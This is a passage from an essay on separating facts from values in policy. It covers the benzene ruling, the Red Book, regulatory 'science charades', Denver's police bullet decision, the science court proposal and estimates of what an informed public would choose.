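The Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four, although the five did not agree on their reasons. Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, started from the statute, which authorised rules "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He pointed out that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, so a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. He concluded that OSHA could set a new limit only after showing that the existing one, more likely than not, left workers at significant risk. He did not decide whether the benefits of a limit must also justify its cost. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court ruled that OSHA need not compare the two.

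In a part of the opinion that only two colleagues joined, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. He thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2% benzene in it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

The risks in Stevens's two examples differ by a factor of a million largely because he compared a single drink of water with repeated exposure to vapour. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 of them. If the risks add up, that person's lifetime risk is about one in 8,000, only eight times smaller than the risk from the vapour. The examples are therefore less helpful than they seem, and Stevens left OSHA to decide how large a risk had to be to count as significant.

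Justice Marshall, who dissented, wrote that facts alone cannot settle whether a risk is tolerable, and Stevens agreed in a footnote. OSHA needs evidence that a risk of a certain size exists, he wrote, but its decision to call that risk significant "will be based largely on policy considerations". He also allowed the agency to interpret uncertain data cautiously and risk protecting workers too much rather than too little, which is a legal form of the argument from the consequences of error.

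The industry's highest estimate, two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, would come to 15 deaths over a 45-year career, or one worker in 2,000. That is half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. OSHA could have accepted that estimate and made the policy judgment that two deaths every six years were too many. Stevens considered whether the agency had meant this, but it had made no such finding. OSHA lost partly because it had declined to make a value judgment that the Court would have allowed.

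Marshall thought the ruling required evidence that nobody could get. Leukaemia can appear from two to more than twenty years after exposure, and employers had kept poor records of how much benzene their workers breathed. Direct evidence about levels between 1 and 10 ppm would therefore not be available in the foreseeable future, and meanwhile the workers would bear the risk. He warned that agencies would have to either wait for deaths or "deceive the public" by calling a risk significant on evidence that could not support the claim. Stevens answered that OSHA had hardly tried to use the evidence it had. The agency later estimated the risk, and in 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit after all.

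### The Red Book

Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of whether to take the science of risk away from the regulators and give it to a separate body. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book, became the standard account of how the two jobs differ. In risk assessment, scientists use the evidence to describe what exposure does to people's health. In risk management, officials choose a response, taking account of engineering, cost and politics as well. The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, which the benzene dispute illustrates:

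| Step | Question about benzene | Position in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does it cause leukaemia? | Yes, at high exposures |
| Dose-response assessment | How much does the risk fall between 10 ppm and 1 ppm? | An industry witness offered a curve; OSHA said nobody could draw one |
| Exposure assessment | How many workers breathe how much? | About 35,000 would have their exposure reduced |
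| Risk characterization | How many people will fall ill, and how sure are we? | At most two deaths every six years (industry); "appreciable" benefits from a cut (OSHA) |

Whether the resulting risk is significant, in Stevens's sense, would then be a matter for risk management.

The Red Book committee did not claim that this division cleanly separated facts from values. It wrote that each of the four steps contains points where the evidence is insufficient and assessors have to infer the risk, which may require policy choices as well as scientific judgment. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader social and economic policy choices in risk management.

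Choices on the scientific side can change a risk estimate enormously. Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, gives the example of the artificial sweetener saccharin. For the same intake, estimates ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, depending on the model scientists used to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. That range is as wide as the apparent gap between Stevens's two examples. An assessor's choice of model could therefore move a chemical from clearly insignificant to arguably significant before any official considered it.

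The committee proposed that agencies settle such choices in advance by publishing guidelines specifying, for instance, which model to use when the evidence does not favour one. Companies and the public could then comment on the general policy, and agencies would not have to argue about it again for every chemical. People who write a guideline before they know which chemicals it will affect also have less opportunity to favour a particular result.

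The committee advised against moving the scientists to a separate organisation. The scientists need to know what officials have to decide, and moving them would not produce more knowledge about the effects of low doses. The EPA has since written that it still follows the Red Book's principles.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had taken a similar view in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980). They thought that separating facts from values clarifies a debate, but the separation is often incomplete. Even a plain count of deaths can contain a value judgment, since it gives the death of a 25-year-old worker the same weight as that of a 64-year-old. People may well want to count that way, but they should know that there are other ways to count.

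### Policy choices presented as science

If agencies had followed the Red Book's advice to state their assumptions, readers could have seen where the science stopped. Wagner, an American law professor, argued in 1995 that they mostly did the opposite. She accused them of a "science charade", exaggerating the role of science in a standard to avoid answering for the policy choices in it.

Wagner borrowed the word "trans-science" from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who used it for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One such question is whether a low dose gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, since showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million rodents. The question sounds like ordinary toxicology, and only people who know the field will realise that no one is going to run the experiment. An agency can therefore make a policy choice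 and describe it as a scientific finding without many outsiders noticing.

She did not think officials always do this on purpose. Some agency scientists keep looking for an answer that research cannot supply, and the agency never issues the standard. Others use their own values to reach an answer and sincerely regard the result as science.

Her best example of deliberate concealment is the EPA's 1979 limit for ozone in outdoor air. The agency's scientists could not agree on a replacement for the existing limit of 0.08 ppm, and the evidence was compatible with anything from 0.08 to 0.25. White House economists argued that the benefits of stricter control fell sharply at 0.16, while a senior EPA official wanted to keep 0.08. The agency first proposed 0.10, then settled on 0.12. Douglas Costle, who ran the EPA, later said that any number would have been "a political loser" and that the choice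 "was a value judgment".

In public, the EPA gave a very different explanation. It published fifteen pages of scientific argument, attributed the choice to "informed scientific judgment", and dealt with the economic impact in four sentences near the end. The number had some basis, since the agency was fairly confident of harm at 0.15 ppm and the law required a margin of safety below that. But the studies did not show how big the margin should be.

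*The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003) summarizes Wagner's account of why agencies present their decisions as expert readings of data. Judges had struck down rules that agencies openly based on policy, and agencies learned that judges were more likely to defer to expert readings. OSHA's defeat over benzene fits this account, since the agency had said openly that it was applying a general policy on carcinogens. Judges upheld the EPA's ozone limit, finding that the agency had considered the relevant studies rationally.

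Administrators also have a political reason to attribute their decisions to science. Saying "I balanced asthma against the cost of cleaner factories" invites complaints from both sides, but an administrator who cites the studies can tell both that the science left little choice. The EPA had a legal reason, too, for not mentioning cost. It read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider cost when setting such limits, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1980. The rule was intended to keep economics from influencing the decision, but its effect was to keep the agency from discussing economics when it explained what it had decided.

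Wagner admits that the ozone decision is unusually well documented, so we can't use it to judge how often officials deliberately hide their reasons. She has broader evidence that agencies leave policy choices unexplained. For example, the National Research Council complained that the EPA had never set out the policy basis for the main assumptions in its cancer guidelines.

She proposed requiring agencies to say which parts of a decision are science and which are policy, and having courts check that they had done so accurately. This would help people like the woman who eats fish from the river below the paper mill, who could argue about how large a margin of safety her family deserves even though she could not have disputed fifteen pages on lung function.

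### Exaggerating the limits of science

Conrad, a lawyer for the American chemical industry's trade association, accepts that the charade is common but complains that agencies also do the reverse. They exaggerate the limits of science so that they can keep regulating by cautious assumptions after better evidence has arrived. Wagner had written that science cannot settle whether to use a model with a safe threshold or one without. Conrad replies that researchers increasingly can settle this for particular chemicals, by working out how a chemical causes tumours and how much of it reaches the organ concerned.

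According to Conrad, a panel that reviewed the EPA's database of chemical risks in 2000 reported that the agency had sometimes presented policy decisions as science. The panel also reported that all sixteen cancer assessments it examined had assumed no safe threshold, and several reviewers objected strongly to this.

Conrad also tries to turn Wagner's argument against her. If science reveals little beyond what huge doses do to mice, he asks, how does she know that there are gaps in regulation, or that any given chemical needs a limit? This goes too far, because we can know that benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, and that the risk at 1 ppm lies within a certain range, without knowing the exact risk. A reasonable person could want a limit on that basis without being able to say exactly what it should be.

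Conrad is more convincing when he argues that the boundary between science and policy moves. Wagner deliberately stretched "trans-science" to cover major disagreements among scientists, and some of those disagreements are eventually resolved. An official who has already classified a question as policy may have little reason to look at new data. Conrad's employer gains when regulators drop cautious assumptions, but that doesn't weaken his objection.

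Both writers assumed that the agency's scientists could at least do their own part honestly. In *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (2025), Wagner doubts that American law lets them. Political officials in the agencies and the White House can intervene at every stage of the scientific work and keep their interventions secret as internal deliberation. Outsiders are supposed to catch any distortion by commenting on the draft, but in health and environmental regulation nearly all the comments come from the regulated companies. Officials also control which outside scientists review the work. She says this holds whichever party is in power, although she was writing as the second Trump administration dismissed many government scientists.

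This is a different problem from the one she described in 1995. Labelling the policy choices in a report is little use if an official has already changed the analysis to suit a policy. She now proposes that agencies voluntarily document why their scientific work is reliable, and that judges defer to them more in return. Judicial deference, which once rewarded the charade, would then reward openness. This would work only if judges could tell whether a process was reliable or just well described.

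### Whether more research ends a dispute

Conrad expects better science to shrink the area of disagreement. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued almost the reverse in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004). In his view, nature is so complicated that each side can find sound facts to support what it already wants. Researchers in different fields also notice different things, so an ecologist and a plant geneticist may study the same modified crop and come away with different worries without either being wrong. More research can therefore give both sides more to argue with, while the conflict of values that drives the dispute goes undiscussed. Sarewitz concluded that people should settle that conflict politically before they expect science to help.

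The case of dioxin supports him. In 1994 the EPA finished a $6 million reassessment of the chemical, which drew on an estimated $1 billion of research. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the opening chapter of a 1996 National Research Council report, notes that the scientific dispute continued afterwards, and that both the people who wrote the assessment and its critics wanted substantially more research. It also describes the plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government spent billions of dollars studying whether the site would leak, and the studies persuaded many technical experts but not most Nevadans. The studies could not answer many opponents' question, which was why a state with no nuclear power plants, which had already hosted the country's nuclear tests, should take everyone else's waste.

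But evidence does settle some disputes. In 1974 OSHA's research arm said only that benzene might cause leukaemia. Two years and several studies later it called the proof conclusive, and by the time of the Supreme Court case the industry no longer contested the link. Sarewitz could correctly reply that the argument moved to low doses, where evidence was scarcer, but by then the two sides were arguing over a much narrower question.

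Chloroform is a harder case for him, because the evidence also applied to low doses. According to Conrad, the EPA used a no-threshold model in 1994 to propose a goal of zero chloroform in drinking water. Later studies indicated that chloroform causes tumours by killing cells, as some scientists believe dioxin does, and not by damaging DNA, so there should be a threshold below which it causes none. Two expert panels supported this conclusion, and in 1998 the EPA itself called the science "well-founded".

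The EPA set the goal at zero anyway, saying that it needed more consultation before departing from a long-held policy. A federal court overturned the goal rather than treat it as a question of values, because Congress had told the agency to use the best available science. The EPA then drafted a goal of 0.07 milligrams per litre.

Chloroform was easier to settle than Yucca Mountain for two reasons. Congress had already chosen the aim, a level with no expected harm to health and an adequate margin of safety. And since 1986 the EPA's guidelines had called for assessors to choose a model that fits the biological evidence where there is any, so the agency had committed to how it would interpret such evidence before it came in. The evidence still did not determine the exact number. The EPA had earlier suggested 0.3 milligrams, and the width of the margin was still partly a policy choice. Sarewitz's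 argument works best where people have not agreed on the aim, or where they use a factual question to express an objection to something else.

### Joining analysis to public deliberation

*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 committee report, argued that the Red Book had brought the public in too late. In the Red Book's model, scientists finish their assessment and then summarise it for whoever has to decide. The 1996 report called this view "seriously deficient", because a careful summary is useless if the scientists have studied the wrong question. It recommended that agencies involve affected people from the start, when choosing what to study, and go back and forth between analysis and discussion until they reach a decision.

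Risk assessors studied a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, before, during and after its construction, and operators carried out test burns to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The tests only increased the controversy. Test burns measure the quantity of pollution, but residents had other objections. Some feared that an incinerator would encourage companies to produce more hazardous waste. Others thought the government could not refuse the plant once the tests were finished, whatever the results, because so much money would already have been spent on it.

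This is recasting, even if nobody intended it. The assessors answered a question about emissions, but the residents' objections to the policy and the process went unanswered. Under the 1996 proposal, residents could have raised those objections early enough to affect what the assessors studied and when the government decided.

The committee had some encouraging examples. In Florida, more than a hundred natural and social scientists worked out what condition people wanted the Everglades to be in before comparing ways to manage the water. They came up with options nobody had considered. Starting in 1992, California invited citizens to help rank the state's environmental risks. Some citizens objected that a ranking by total risk ignores who bears it, and in response the project's analysts paid more attention to how risks were distributed. The main-road resident in Bethnal Green would have wanted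 the same, since she had complained about her own street and was told about average air quality.

These projects came before the report, and the committee chose them to illustrate its argument. They show that deliberation can change what experts measure, but not how often it leads to better decisions or fewer disputes. California's project pleased some participants, dismayed others, and set off a wider argument about the aims of environmental policy. The process is also slow and expensive, so the committee recommended the full version only for a small number of important and contentious decisions. People who have discussed a risk thoroughly may still want different things. If a town's residents object to any incinerator, asking them early will not win them over, but officials will learn of the objection before paying for the test burns.

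## Denver's police bullets: a dispute settled by separating facts from values

In the mid-1970s two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, helped end a dispute over police ammunition in Denver, Colorado. They asked officials what a bullet should do, then asked experts which bullets did it. Their 1976 paper in *Science*, "Science, Values, and Human Judgment", describes one of the clearest practical successes of separating facts from values.

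### Arguing for one bullet or another

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. Their chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters said it would flatten on impact, making it stop people more effectively, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points caused far worse injuries. These opponents called them "dum-dum" bullets, the expanding kind that an 1899 international declaration banned in war. Denver's public library holds a proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

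Police departments elsewhere were making the same change. In September 1973 the federal Law Enforcement Standards Laboratory (LESL) had hired US Army ballistics researchers to study police ammunition. According to LESL's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, the researchers compared the cartridges then on sale partly by their potential to incapacitate people. A city can't learn from such a comparison how to weigh incapacitating a gunman against injuring him.

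Denver held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts. The American psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) quotes Hammond and Adelman's account at length in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. People argued for one bullet or another because nobody had separated what a bullet should accomplish from how particular bullets behave. Policymakers and ballistics experts were each making judgments in the other's field, and making them poorly.

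An expert who testified that the hollow-point was "the better bullet" would be combining an estimate of its effect on the body with a view about how much an officer's safety should count against a suspect's injuries. A councillor who trusted his knowledge of wounds but disagreed with his priorities would have to accept or reject both together.

### Who rates and who weighs

Hammond and Adelman's procedure has four steps:

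1. Policymakers say which effects of a bullet matter. In Denver they named three: stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire; the probability of serious injury; and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rate each bullet on each of these dimensions, without saying which one the city should buy.
3. Policymakers decide how much weight each dimension should have.
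4. Someone multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results.

If a high rating is always good, the formula is:

score = (w₁ × stopping) + (w₂ × avoiding injury) + (w₃ × sparing bystanders)

This is the probability-and-weight model, with different people supplying the probabilities and the weights. The Red Book later made a similar division, giving risk assessment to scientists and risk management to officials. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that Adelman made the division used in Denver a general rule and added that analysts should combine the two kinds of judgment openly, so that everyone can see what each implies.

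Some evidence supports asking experts only to rate. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded features of each biopsy and then judged the overall severity of the disease. Their judgments did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find.

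A formula also helps people apply their judgments consistently. Dhami and Mumpower review laboratory experiments in which pairs of people who judged problems by different rules had to agree on joint answers. Over time their rules became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because they applied the new rules inconsistently. Two councillors with the same priorities could disagree about bullets for the same reason, and a written set of weights would show them that their priorities matched.

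Hammond later argued with Harvey and Hastie, in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992), that policymakers often use science poorly, partly because they overlook existing methods for coping with uncertain scientific judgments.

### The bullet that Denver chose

The experts' ratings showed that a bullet can stop people better without injuring them worse. Serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend largely on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends largely on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet that makes a wide, shallow wound can stop people effectively with less risk of serious injury or harm to bystanders.

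The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The calculation favored a bullet that was better than the standard round-nosed one in all three respects. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended, though it may have had less stopping power. Hammond and Adelman wrote that the city council "and all other parties concerned" accepted the new bullet and that the police were using it. They were reporting their own success, but people in Denver could easily have contradicted them if the police had not adopted the bullet.

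By Stevenson's test, this dispute was partly about values. The parties never resolved their differences in priorities, but they no longer had to do so to agree on a bullet.

### Three invented bullets

Suppose, for example, that experts rate three bullets from 0 to 100 on each of three dimensions. The police give stopping a weight of 0.6 and the other two dimensions 0.2 each, while their critics give stopping 0.2 and the others 0.4 each.

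| | Stopping | Avoiding injury | Sparing bystanders | Score with police weights | Score with critics' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet A | 90 | 20 | 30 | 64 | 38 |
| Bullet B | 30 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Bullet C | 80 | 70 | 70 | **76** | **72** |

Bullet C isn't the best on any single dimension, but it scores highest with both sets of weights. If the two kinds of harm split the remaining weight equally, C scores highest whenever stopping has a weight between about 0.17 and 0.82, so the two sides could disagree even more sharply about priorities and still choose the same bullet.

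Suppose nobody made bullet C. The police would choose A, their critics would choose B, and more accurate ratings wouldn't make them agree. With equal weights, B would win by about 63 to 47, but the police could fairly object that this was no compromise. Two of the three dimensions concern harm, and a bullet that does badly on one does badly on the other, so equal weights give harm two-thirds of the total. If officials had listed "harm" as one dimension, averaged its two ratings, and given harm and stopping half the weight each, A would have won by 57.5 to 55. Whoever lists the dimensions can therefore change the result, even if every dimension on the list gets equal weight.

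Dawes defends equal weights in general on the grounds that they often predict almost as well as the best possible weights. At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of graduate students' test scores, college grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave them, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgments.

This defence doesn't carry over well to bullets. Dawes could check the Oregon formula against what the faculty later thought, but no later observation will reveal which bullet was best overall, because that depends on the weights. Changing the weights also matters much more when one good thing comes at the expense of another. Suppose one person counts stopping twice as much as avoiding harm, and another does the reverse. If the two ratings vary equally and have a correlation of r, the correlation between the two people's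 total scores is:

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When the ratings are unrelated (r = 0), the correlation between the two people's scores is 0.8, the figure Dawes gives, and the two will mostly rank the bullets alike. When bullets that stop people well strongly tend to cause more harm (r = −0.8), the correlation between their scores is zero, and one person's scores don't help predict the other's.

### Why it worked

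Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight of the bullets were on the Pareto frontier. For every other bullet, some alternative was at least as good on both stopping and harm and better on one of them. Anyone who cared about both would therefore choose one of the eight, whatever weights they used. The ratings alone ruled out the standard round-nosed bullet, since the one Denver adopted was better in every respect. The unresolved disagreement about weights affected only the choice among the eight.

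It also mattered that policymakers named the dimensions before they knew which bullet would benefit. The experts' task still involved values, because someone has to decide which injuries are "serious", just as judges had to decide which suffering was "severe". In *The Science Court*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (1993) explains that a value can remain in a statement of fact if all sides share it or if it is too subtle to affect the decision, so people need to remove only the values that divide them. Even if Putnam is right that description and evaluation are entangled in many words, then, a city could still use such words to choose a bullet.

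The procedure can handle some objections to a dimension. If a police union says that injuries to a person shooting at an officer shouldn't count at all, it is asking for a weight of zero, and the others can see what difference that would make. An objection that can't be traded against the other dimensions is harder to handle. Suppose bullet C is a hollow-point, and a civil liberties group holds that no police force should use a kind of bullet banned in war. The group will refuse C however well it scores, and the city is back to choosing between A and B.

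A resident may instead object that the police shoot too many people, or too many people from her neighbourhood, whatever bullet they use. Adding this objection as a fourth dimension wouldn't change how the bullets ranked if they all received the same rating on it. Officials who told her that the new bullet had answered her complaint would be treating it as a complaint about bullets. She might well accept the new bullet as the least harmful one available and still have the same complaint.

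### Kantrowitz's science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had a more ambitious plan for separating facts from values. In 1967 he proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later renamed the science court. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) says Kantrowitz worried about "mixed decisions", which have both a scientific part and a political or moral part. Governments usually asked advisory committees about the science, but he thought committee members often had preconceived ideas and that the public could not hold them to account. He wanted a separate hearing on the scientific part, before judges who were not advocates for either side.

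Mazur, who had independently proposed something similar, helped develop the plan. Scientists on opposite sides would first list the relevant facts they both accepted. They would then argue about the rest before judges who understood science but did not specialize in the subject. The judges could say how many cancers a given amount of radiation might cause, but not how many cancers people should accept in return for electricity.

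The Ford administration set up a task force, and about 250 people discussed its plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in 1976. Critics found the plan naive and authoritarian. Jurs quotes one who called it "inherently unworkable", and it reminded others of George Orwell's *1984*. Some denied that anyone could separate the scientific questions from the political ones. Even so, by January 1977 the leaders of the major scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter became president that month, his administration had other priorities, and the experiment never took place.

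Mazur and Kantrowitz did run small versions at universities. In one, Mazur refereed between scientists who disagreed about whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines are dangerous. They had testified at the same hearings but never discussed their disagreements directly. Two scientists who believed in the danger listed their factual claims, and their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The two revised the list, and their opponents mostly found it much better. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981), a chapter adapted from an article he wrote with the same two scientists, Mazur observes that people in an argument may find it useful to word a factual claim so that others can't easily evaluate it.

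Mazur concluded from these trials that isolating the factual questions is easy in practice, and that opponents disagree about fewer facts than people expect. Nobody could resolve the disagreements that remained, usually because the data didn't exist. He therefore decided that a science court didn't need judges, only a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

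The trials were more like college seminars than court hearings, and their organizers supported the idea, so the trials are weak evidence of what would happen if a real decision were at stake. Even if Mazur's conclusion is right, people may fail to isolate the right questions, as the assessors of the East Liverpool incinerator did.

In Denver, Hammond and Adelman began with what officials wanted a bullet to do, so they could look beyond the hollow-point and round-nosed bullets in dispute. A science court might instead have ruled on whether hollow-points cause worse wounds, the question people were already arguing about. That ruling would have strengthened one side without giving the other a reason to accept the result.

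Both methods need the parties to cooperate. Mazur found that in every trial, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while its opponents had to be prodded, apparently because they had little to gain and might lose their advantage. A police department that could already buy whatever bullets it liked would have had little reason to help its critics draw up a list of dimensions.

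## Estimating what people would want if they knew more

Hammond and Adelman asked Denver's officials what they wanted from a bullet and accepted their answers. But people sometimes favour a policy only because they are wrong about what it does. Political scientists have a statistical method for estimating what a population would favour if everyone in it were well informed, which they call the population's enlightened preferences. Some philosophers want such estimates to decide elections, which would mean that statisticians answer a question voters now answer themselves.

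*Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's demanding definition of enlightened preferences as those people would have "if their information were perfect", including what they would learn by living through the results of each choice. Researchers can't survey people who have perfect information, so they use a quiz to measure how much people know.

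### How the estimate works

The method has four steps:

1. Interview a large sample of people. Ask what they think of a policy, test their knowledge of politics, and record traits such as age, income, education and religion.
2. Fit a model that predicts each person's opinion from their knowledge, their traits and the interactions between the two.
3. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leave their traits alone, and recalculate the probability that each person supports the policy.
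4. Average these probabilities. The difference between this average and the support people actually reported is called the information effect.

With a single trait X, and knowledge K running from 0 to 1, the model is:

probability of support = F(a + bK + cX + dKX)

F converts any number into a probability, and the researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the survey. In step 3 she sets K to 1, which gives F(a + b + (c + d)X). The interaction term, d, allows knowledge to move different people in different directions. Learning how a road closure works might make cyclists keener on it and drivers less keen. Without d, she would have to assume that this knowledge pushes both groups the same way.

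Suppose a council asks residents whether to scrap some road closures, and the residents are alike in every trait the council records. Sixty per cent of them know little about the closures, and 60% of this group want to scrap them. The other 40% know a lot, and only 40% of this group want to scrap them. Overall support for scrapping is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. The model predicts that if the less informed residents knew more, they would support scrapping at the same rate as the well-informed, so overall support would fall to 40%.

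But some residents may have read about the scheme because they already cared about quiet streets, which the survey didn't ask about. If this difference in values explains half the gap between the two groups, information would lower the less informed group's figure only to 50%.

| Share of the gap due to knowledge | Less informed residents, once informed | Residents already informed | Overall support for scrapping |
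|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Half | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If f is the share of the gap that knowledge explains, overall support is 52 − 12f. It drops below 50% once f exceeds one-sixth, so the estimate of 40% could be badly wrong and the majority would still change sides. But f need not lie between 0 and 1. If knowledge makes people more willing to scrap the closures, and the informed residents' love of quiet streets hides this, f is negative and the true figure is above 52%.

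### Presidents, policies and Brexit

*Uninformed votes* (Bartels, 1996) applied the method to six American presidential elections. It tested whether uninformed voters use shortcuts, such as a candidate's party, to vote as they would if they knew more, and whether their mistakes cancel out across millions of people. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the fully informed estimate. Much of this did cancel out, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, an article in The Wilson Quarterly, that actual votes fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

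Even so, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) points out in *The case for modelled democracy* that the actual winner would still have won in all six elections. Simulations elsewhere found that the outcome would likely have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where voters had more parties to choose from.

Althaus simulated how opinions on policy would change if everyone knew more. An individual's probability of supporting a policy changed by 12.8 points on average, and the public's overall support by 6.5. The public's apparent preference changed on nearly half of the questions about governance. The simulated public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and on how much government should do.

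In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) examined how particular facts, such as whether crime is rising and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, affect people's political judgments. He combined ordinary survey analysis with randomized experiments, in which researchers give a fact to some respondents and not to others. He found that such facts influence judgments considerably, and that tests of general political knowledge don't adequately capture this influence, since someone who can name the Speaker of the House can still be wrong about the crime rate.

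Two later studies estimate how an informed public would have voted in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Both use the British Election Study's interviews from 2017. Ahlstrom-Vij, a philosopher, used 1,467 respondents and compared three models. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, used 2,067 and counted the 26% who answered all six quiz questions correctly as fully informed. They reweighted the sample so that informed and uninformed respondents were similar in age, gender, income and education.

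| Study | What the model holds constant | Remain before | Remain if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij | Demographic traits | 49.4% | 55.7% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij | The same, plus party and union membership | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij | The same, plus authoritarian attitudes | 49.4% | 51.9% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen | Demographic traits | 48.1% | 58.7% |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen | The same, plus party | 48.1% | 57.8% |

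Every version gives Remain a majority, but the information effect ranges from 2.5 to 10.6 points. The starting figures may explain a little of that range, since 49.4% is Remain's share in Ahlstrom-Vij's sample and 48.1% is its share in the real result. The appendix to Ahlstrom-Vij's paper lists no interactions for these models, so they assume that more knowledge makes both farmers and students more likely to support Remain.

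### Letting the estimate decide

The philosopher Jason Brennan is a leading defender of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. *In defense of epistocracy* (Brennan, 2022) describes a system called enlightened preference voting, which is milder than allowing only knowledgeable people to vote. All citizens vote, and officials then estimate what a public with the same demographic make-up would have chosen if it had been fully informed.

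Ahlstrom-Vij proposes much the same thing but calls it "modelled democracy" and denies that it is epistocracy. Voters would complete a long interview instead of marking a ballot, and the side with more simulated support would win. In the referendum example, Remain would have won with 54.5%, although only 49.4% of the sample had voted for it.

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this would still be rule by the people, because what people really prefer is what they would prefer if they were informed. In his example, a voter chooses between two economic policies that are identical except that one cuts immigration. She picks that one because she mistakenly believes that immigration harms the economy. If somebody corrected her, she would choose the other policy and deny that she had ever wanted the cut. She would also regret her own vote more than a stranger's vote for the same policy. He thinks this is because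 she had acted against her own preference.

The example is convincing because the voter makes one of Hume's two kinds of error. She wants prosperity throughout and is wrong only about how to get it. Another voter might vote for the same policy because she likes her town as it is, and learning more economics might not change her mind. A researcher who knows only their votes, traits and quiz scores can't tell the two voters apart.

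Regret is weaker evidence of what people really wanted than Ahlstrom-Vij suggests, because people can regret their past desires as well as their past beliefs. A woman who bullied a classmate at school may feel much worse about it than about bullying she reads of in the news, but that doesn't mean she secretly didn't want to do it.

His argument also gives no reason to adjust the votes of people who weren't mistaken. Suppose a Leave voter answers every question correctly. The model replaces her vote with probabilities, perhaps 0.4 for Leave and 0.6 for Remain, based on how informed people with her traits tended to vote. Across all informed voters, these fractions should add up to roughly the right totals. But she could still fairly complain that she knew what she was voting for and that officials had counted her vote mostly for Remain.

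### Why some people know more than others

Even if political knowledge improves each person's vote, the people who have it may not vote better than the people who lack it, because knowledge isn't assigned at random. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare it with statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those already at risk.

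Some people become informed because they had the opportunity, for instance by going to university, and others because they had a motive. Partisans may collect political facts to win arguments, while open-minded people with little interest in politics never bother. Ingham and Wiens direct their objection mainly at plans to restrict the vote. The enlightened preference method avoids part of the objection, because researchers can compare people with the same education and income. They can't easily compare people with the same motives, because surveys seldom measure motives.

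The Brexit models show how much a single omission can matter. Ahlstrom-Vij measured authoritarian attitudes with three questions, about respect for traditional British values, the death penalty and tougher sentences. Adding these attitudes to the model cut the information effect from 5.1 points to 2.5, almost exactly half, as in the road closure example.

He nevertheless thinks the best model leaves these attitudes out. In his view, people may be born with a tendency towards authoritarianism, but how it develops depends partly on what they learn. If knowledge makes people less authoritarian, then holding their attitudes constant hides part of what knowledge does. But if authoritarian people are less inclined to follow politics, leaving their attitudes out makes an effect of values look like an effect of knowledge. Researchers can't tell which is happening from interviews carried out at only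 one time.

The same uncertainty affects conclusions about trends. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that information effects on American opinions about immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws shrank between 2004 and 2016, and took this as evidence that the country had entered a post-truth era. But these effects would also have shrunk if the values of informed and uninformed Americans had become more alike.

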